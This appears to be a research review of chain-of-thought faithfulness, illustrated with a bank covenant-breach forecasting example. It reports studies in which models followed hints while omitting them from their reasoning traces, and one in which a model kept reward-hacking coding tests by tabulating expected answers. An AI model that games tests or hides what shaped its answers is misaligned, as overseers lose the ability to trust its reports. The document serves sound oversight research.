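In one experiment, a model learned arithmetic from problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, it learned to follow wrong hints, usually without mentioning them. All four changes made it mention the hint much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it considerably more accurate when the hint was wrong.

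In another experiment, a model had to fix faulty code but earned its reward by passing tests it could see. It often wrote a table of the expected answers instead of fixing the code. Three of the changes made it reveal this in its trace far more often, but it kept cheating.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics without hints gave a similar result when later tested with wrong hints. With CoT Gradient, it followed the hints about as often as with ordinary training, but it was much more likely to include them in its trace. Its accuracy without hints did not suffer.

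In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) change both the training data and the way the model answers. Some of their training examples pair a question with a trace that argues for a different answer, and the model learns to give the answer the trace supports. In others, the question contains a misleading cue or is missing, while the trace and the answer stay the same. When the trained model writes an answer, an attention mask stops it from attending to most of the question, so it has to work from the trace.

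The faithfulness score combines four tests. Across three models and four sets of questions, CASE beat the best competing method in each setting by an average of 37%. Its average accuracy was 74.88%, compared with 74.80% for the strongest competitors.

Most of the gain came from the mask. For Llama-3.1-8B on an easy set of science questions, the score was 0.165 without CASE, 0.217 with the training alone, 0.627 with the mask alone and 0.646 with both. Part of the mask's effect is almost automatic, because one of the four tests replaces the trace with dots, and a model that also cannot look back at the question has little left to answer from. The mask also does not guarantee that the visible words carry the information, because the model's activations for the trace can retain details of the question that are missing from the written trace.

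### When a stronger link makes the forecast worse

Suppose the model writes its stock paragraph about steady trading but also uses the accounts directly. The paragraph points to 11.5% and the accounts point to 43%. If the model gives them equal weight, it answers about 27%. If training raises the paragraph's weight to 90%, the answer falls to about 15%, and if the paragraph gets all the weight, it falls to 11.5%. The answer now follows the trace closely, but the forecast is worse because training has removed the only way the evidence could affect it.

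CASE could train a model to let the base case decide the answer without support from the input if a developer applied it to forecasts without checking the base cases. The examples with altered traces would teach the model to answer 11.5% after a paragraph about steady trading, even when the accounts supported a different figure. The mask would then prevent the model from attending to the accounts as it wrote the number.

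This would even count as an improvement on one of the four faithfulness tests. The test keeps the trace fixed, changes the question, and lowers the score if the answer changes. A model that noticed the falling earnings despite its templated paragraph, and changed its answer, would score lower.

Completeness seems to offer some protection, since it requires the trace to contain any information the answer takes from the input. To test this, suppose half of a bank's files show falling earnings and half show rising ones. A forecast that always matches the file then carries 1 bit of information about the file. The table compares three models using the mutual information between input and trace, described earlier.

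| How the model works | Input and trace, I(C;R) | Input and answer once the trace is known, I(C;A\|R) | Input and answer, I(C;A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a stock base case but answers from the accounts | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Draws its base case from the accounts and answers from it | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Writes a stock base case and answers from it | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Completeness requires the middle column to be zero. The model that answers from the accounts without mentioning them correctly fails this test. But the model with a grounded base case and the model that ignores the accounts both pass perfectly. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an uninformative output can satisfy completeness trivially. Sufficiency and necessity don't distinguish these two models either, because the stock base case determines the forecast, and changing it changes the forecast.

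A developer can therefore fix poor completeness either by getting the evidence into the trace or by making the answer independent of the evidence. Rewards for accuracy should favour the first. CASE could hardly have kept its accuracy near 75% if its traces had stopped depending on the questions. Accuracy rewards protect less against the second when the task is forecasting rare events, because a constant answer can score well, as in the supply-chain data described earlier.

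A trace can also be complete without including what influenced it. Macar and colleagues took traces in which a model had followed a misleading hint without mentioning it, and pasted progressively longer pieces of them into prompts without the hint. The longer the piece, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had gradually biased the reasoning, so its influence was already in the text. If a banker's opinion shaped the covenant base case in the same way, the trace could score well on completeness without any mention of the banker.

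To guard against a stock base case, the developer would have to measure the link from the input to the base case separately, for example with the paired files described earlier. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues include such a test among their measures of faithfulness.

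## Keeping the evidence fixed and changing the question or the role

The paired files described earlier change the evidence and keep the question the same. Researchers can also keep the evidence the same and change something that should not matter, such as the order of the words in the question or the role the prompt assigns to the model. If the assessment then changes by more than it does between repeated runs, something other than the evidence influenced it.

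An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. A model that gives every firm an 11.5% chance of breaching its covenant will give that figure however anyone asks, so it may look reliable even though it hasn't used the file.

### Asking which of two things is bigger, both ways round

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where the correct answer to one is yes and to the other no. Each question was asked in a separate conversation. After filtering out ambiguous pairs, they had 4,834 on topics such as the locations of places and the release dates of films, and they collected ten answers to each question from each of 15 models. The prompts contained no documents, so the only evidence was what the model remembered.

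In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It pointed out that the two are in different hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it stopped reasoning about hemispheres, argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered no again. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

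A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5%.
- That lean pointed to the wrong answer on the question it got wrong more often.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
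| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure represents two pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their pairs are still ambiguous, so ambiguity alone could account for the lowest rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer at least once on 27% of the questions when its thinking was limited to 1,024 tokens (pieces of text). With a limit of 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 6.5%, and its unfaithfulness rate rose slightly.

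On the other hand, the conditions are strict enough to miss a moderate lean. A model that answers one question correctly ten times out of ten and the reversed one six times out of ten does not count as unfaithful, because the difference is only 40 percentage points. A lean of that size could still greatly affect a forecast.

Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the pattern to post-hoc reasoning. Alternatively, a different wording may lead the model to recall different facts and reason honestly from those. This could explain many of the cases, since among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 52% of those pairs involved only inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for the same film. But in a median of 18%, the model used the same facts and changed its argument, which differences in recall cannot explain. Recall is also a weaker explanation when the facts are in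 the prompt, as in the covenant example, although a model could still pick different figures from the same file.

### The chance of a breach and the chance of no breach

Reversed questions are harder to use for matters of judgement, because two different arguments may both be reasonable. Asking for probabilities makes the test easier, because the chance of a breach and the chance of no breach should add up to 100%, as with the paired wordings in *OptimismBench*.

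Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, call this the negation check and use it with nine other rules of probability. The researcher should ask the two questions in separate conversations, because a model that can see its first answer may subtract it from 100. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, test both arrangements and treat agreement within one conversation as the weaker requirement.

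Suppose the model gives an 11.5% chance of a breach and, when asked the other way, a 57% chance of no breach. These add up to 68.5% instead of 100%. The traces would probably show that the mismatch arose because the model used a stock base case of steady trading in one conversation and falling earnings in the other.

Forecasts vary between runs, so the totals will rarely be exactly 100%. Paleka and colleagues measure the size of a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against both forecasts. If p is the stated chance of a breach and q the stated chance of no breach, the violation is:

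V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

V is zero when p and q add up to 1. A pair fails if V is 0.01 or more, which is roughly the value for forecasts of 50% and 60%. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, so forecasts of 11.5% and 81% fail with a V of 0.011, although their sum is only 7.5 points short of 100%.

One pair of answers would not be enough, though. If each forecast has a standard deviation of eight points, as the forecasting agent's did on difficult questions, their total has a standard deviation of about 11 points. More than a third of the time, chance alone would put the total at least ten points away from 100%. Averaging ten runs of each question would reduce the standard deviation of the total to about 3.6 points.

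Recent models do show violations of this size. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on logically linked questions and found that the sum of the probabilities the model wrote for a statement and its negation differed from 100% by 12 points on average. The gap was 29 points when the researchers read the probabilities from the model's first token instead.

But a model can pass this test while relying on a stock base case. If it always assumes steady trading, it will give 11.5% for a breach and 88.5% for no breach, which add up to 100% just as 43% and 57% do. Playing down the adverse case in both conversations does not change the total either. The test detects estimates that change with the wording, which is a different fault.

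Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. They then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to related questions until they agreed. It became more consistent on the rules it was adjusted for, but its forecasts did not become more accurate.

### The same filing read by a short-seller

*The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to the covenant example. It kept the passages from a company filing identical and changed the assistant's role. The study tested 12 open models on 3,575 annual and quarterly reports from large American companies. Each prompt assigned the role of a neutral analyst or one of nine others, such as a long-only investor (who buys shares and hopes they rise) or a short-seller (who profits when they fall).

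The model had to give two scores, each from −1 (very negative about the company) to +1 (very positive). The personalised score could reflect the role, but the instructions required the evidence-only score not to depend on any role or user.

The evidence-only score still shifted from the neutral score when every role received the same eight passages. Averaged over the models and the four roles in the main analysis, this shift was 69% as large as when the role could also affect which passages the model received. Most of the effect therefore came from how the model interpreted the text rather than from which text it read.

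This table gives the average shift in the evidence-only score, compared with the neutral analyst, for six of the models on identical passages.

| Model | Short-seller | Long-only investor | Credit analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.72 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.43 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | −0.38 | +0.08 | +0.04 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.33 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.20 | +0.14 | −0.01 |
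| Gemma-4-31B | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.17 |

The short-seller column includes the largest and smallest shifts among all 12 models for that role. The largest, −0.72, is more than a third of the whole scale, while Gemma-4-31B hardly shifted.

The credit analyst's prompt told the model to focus on debt, covenants and the chance of credit deterioration, yet it raised the score in nine of the 12 models. This may be because large companies can usually repay their debts, even when their shares are a poor investment. If so, the role changed the question the model was answering as well as its outlook. The short-seller's prompt likewise told the model to look for hidden liabilities. These instructions conflict with the demand for a neutral score, so the study measures how well a model can keep them from affecting the score.

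One Coca-Cola filing from October 2023 reported $15.4 billion in cash and investments and a potential tax bill of $5.6 billion. DeepSeek-V3.1 was given identical passages from it in two roles. It gave an evidence-only score of +0.20 and recommended buying as a long-only investor, but gave −0.30 and recommended selling as a short-seller. It described the tax dispute as manageable in the first role and as a major red flag in the second. This is an extreme case, because the researchers chose the filing with the widest gap between these two roles. That gap was 1.20 when the role also influenced the choice of passages, compared with 0.50 when the passages were identical, so the choice of passages accounted for more than half of it.

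When the prompt instead made the assistant a neutral analyst and mentioned that the user worried about large losses, the shift was a median of 73% smaller than with the short-seller role. A bank that wants a neutral forecast should probably describe its concerns as the user's rather than tell the model to be a sceptic.

This implies that the role can supply part of a base case that the model appears to draw from the file. A cautious role might lead the model to expect falling earnings, and an optimistic one to expect steady trading, with true details from the accounts to support either. However, Asaad and colleagues measured scores, and the response format put the score before any rationale. A model that did no reasoning beforehand could not have reached its score through a written base case.

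Within a given role, companies in the top fifth by score earned on average about 3 percentage points more over the next year than those in the bottom fifth. Some of this gap could come from the model's memory of what happened, since the filings date from 2013 to 2024. But it suggests that a role shifts the general level of the scores while the filing still helps decide which companies score higher.

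A researcher could separate the two influences in the covenant example by changing both the role and the file. These invented breach forecasts show four possible results.

| What the forecast depends on | Falling earnings, neutral | Falling earnings, short-seller | Rising earnings, neutral | Rising earnings, short-seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accounts | 43% | 43% | 5% | 5% |
| The accounts and the role | 43% | 60% | 5% | 15% |
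| The role | 12% | 43% | 12% | 43% |
| Neither | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

The model that depends only on its role gives a sensible forecast of 43% when it plays a short-seller and the firm's earnings are falling. Its base case would match the accounts, but it would write the same one for a thriving firm. Changing only the role would identify this model. That test would not distinguish the model that uses the accounts from the one that uses neither the accounts nor the role, because neither model's forecast changes with the role.

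### One case in eight framings

A bank usually wants a forecast to help it make a decision, and the stakes of that decision can change the forecast. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* with 200 cases from 20 subjects, including corporate bankruptcy, loan defaults and hospital readmissions. They asked for the probability of an event five times without mentioning a decision, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they presented the same evidence with a choice to make, and asked for both a probability and a decision.

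They described each choice in eight ways: as an intervention, an insurance policy, a bet, a tradable contract, a flat fee against a contingent one, an offer to sell now or hold out, and two statements of relative costs or rewards. The stakes were equivalent in all eight. If acting unnecessarily costs F and failing to act costs M, the model should act when its probability is at least:

F / (F + M)

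Suppose that demanding extra security from the firm costs the bank 100 if there is no breach, and that failing to demand it leaves the bank 500 worse off if there is one. The bank should then demand security when the probability of a breach is above 100/600, or about 17%. A model that forecasts 11.5% should choose not to demand it in all eight framings, and one that forecasts 43% should choose to demand it in all eight.

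The six models were small open ones with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters. Without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it had given in the same response. With step-by-step reasoning, the rate fell to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models but was still 15% to 50% for the smaller ones.

The probabilities also shifted when the prompt mentioned costs and payoffs, although the evidence was the same. After allowing for ordinary variation between runs, the typical shift was 16 to 24 percentage points without reasoning and 10 to 27 points with it. In the covenant example, doubling the weight of the adverse case moves the forecast by only eight points. A bank that asks "Should we demand more security?" might therefore get a different base case from one that asks only for the chance of a breach.

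Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on their own original probabilities, paired with the decisions that followed from them. Training on short answers without reasoning reduced contradictory decisions in every model and cut the shift in probabilities to between 2 and 12 points. The improvement in decisions carried over well to new subjects but less well to new kinds of framing, where 16% to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability. The improvement in probabilities carried over to new framings, but the shift was two to three times as large in new subjects.

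Training with reasoning gave the most consistent decisions overall, with errors below 2% on familiar framings for three of the models. But on kinds of framing absent from training, three models did worse than when they were simply asked to reason step by step.

This training does not improve the original probability, because it never uses the actual outcomes. If a model forecast 11.5% from a stock base case, training would teach it to keep that figure and take no action on the firm in all eight framings. Its decisions would be coherent, but the bank would miss a risk that called for action.

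### Hints, and whether the trace mentions them

Hint tests, such as the one Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran with a professor's opinion, also leave the question's substance unchanged. Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that they used cues such as an opinion attributed to an expert, or a pattern in where the correct answers appeared in a set of examples. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their explanations.

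Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in 2025, in the experiments mentioned earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Anthropic cautions that these were artificial multiple-choice tests and that the questions may have been too easy to require written reasoning. Leaving out an influence might be harder for a model that needs its trace to reach an answer.

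Young repeated the main test on 12 open models with 498 questions and similar hints. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with the number of parameters a model used.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier 39%. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge may have accepted a wider range of acknowledgements. The choice of judge does affect the score. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 for the main results and compared it with an automated check that searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models. The table shows how often each method found an acknowledgement.

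| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion ranks second lowest by one method and highest by the other. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor's view, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning relied on it. A model could likewise mention a senior banker's opinion in passing in a covenant trace without acknowledging that it had shaped the base case.

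In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A bank that receives only the final report would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements.

Hint tests don't measure whether the model used the file. The model can write a boilerplate base case in which trading stabilises without any hint favouring that outcome. The tests also count only the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Suppose a researcher adds the banker's opinion to 100 covenant files. The model changes its forecast in ten of them and acknowledges the banker in nine of those ten, so it scores 90%. In the other 90 files it writes the same paragraph about steady trading and answers 11.5%, and none of those forecasts affects its score.
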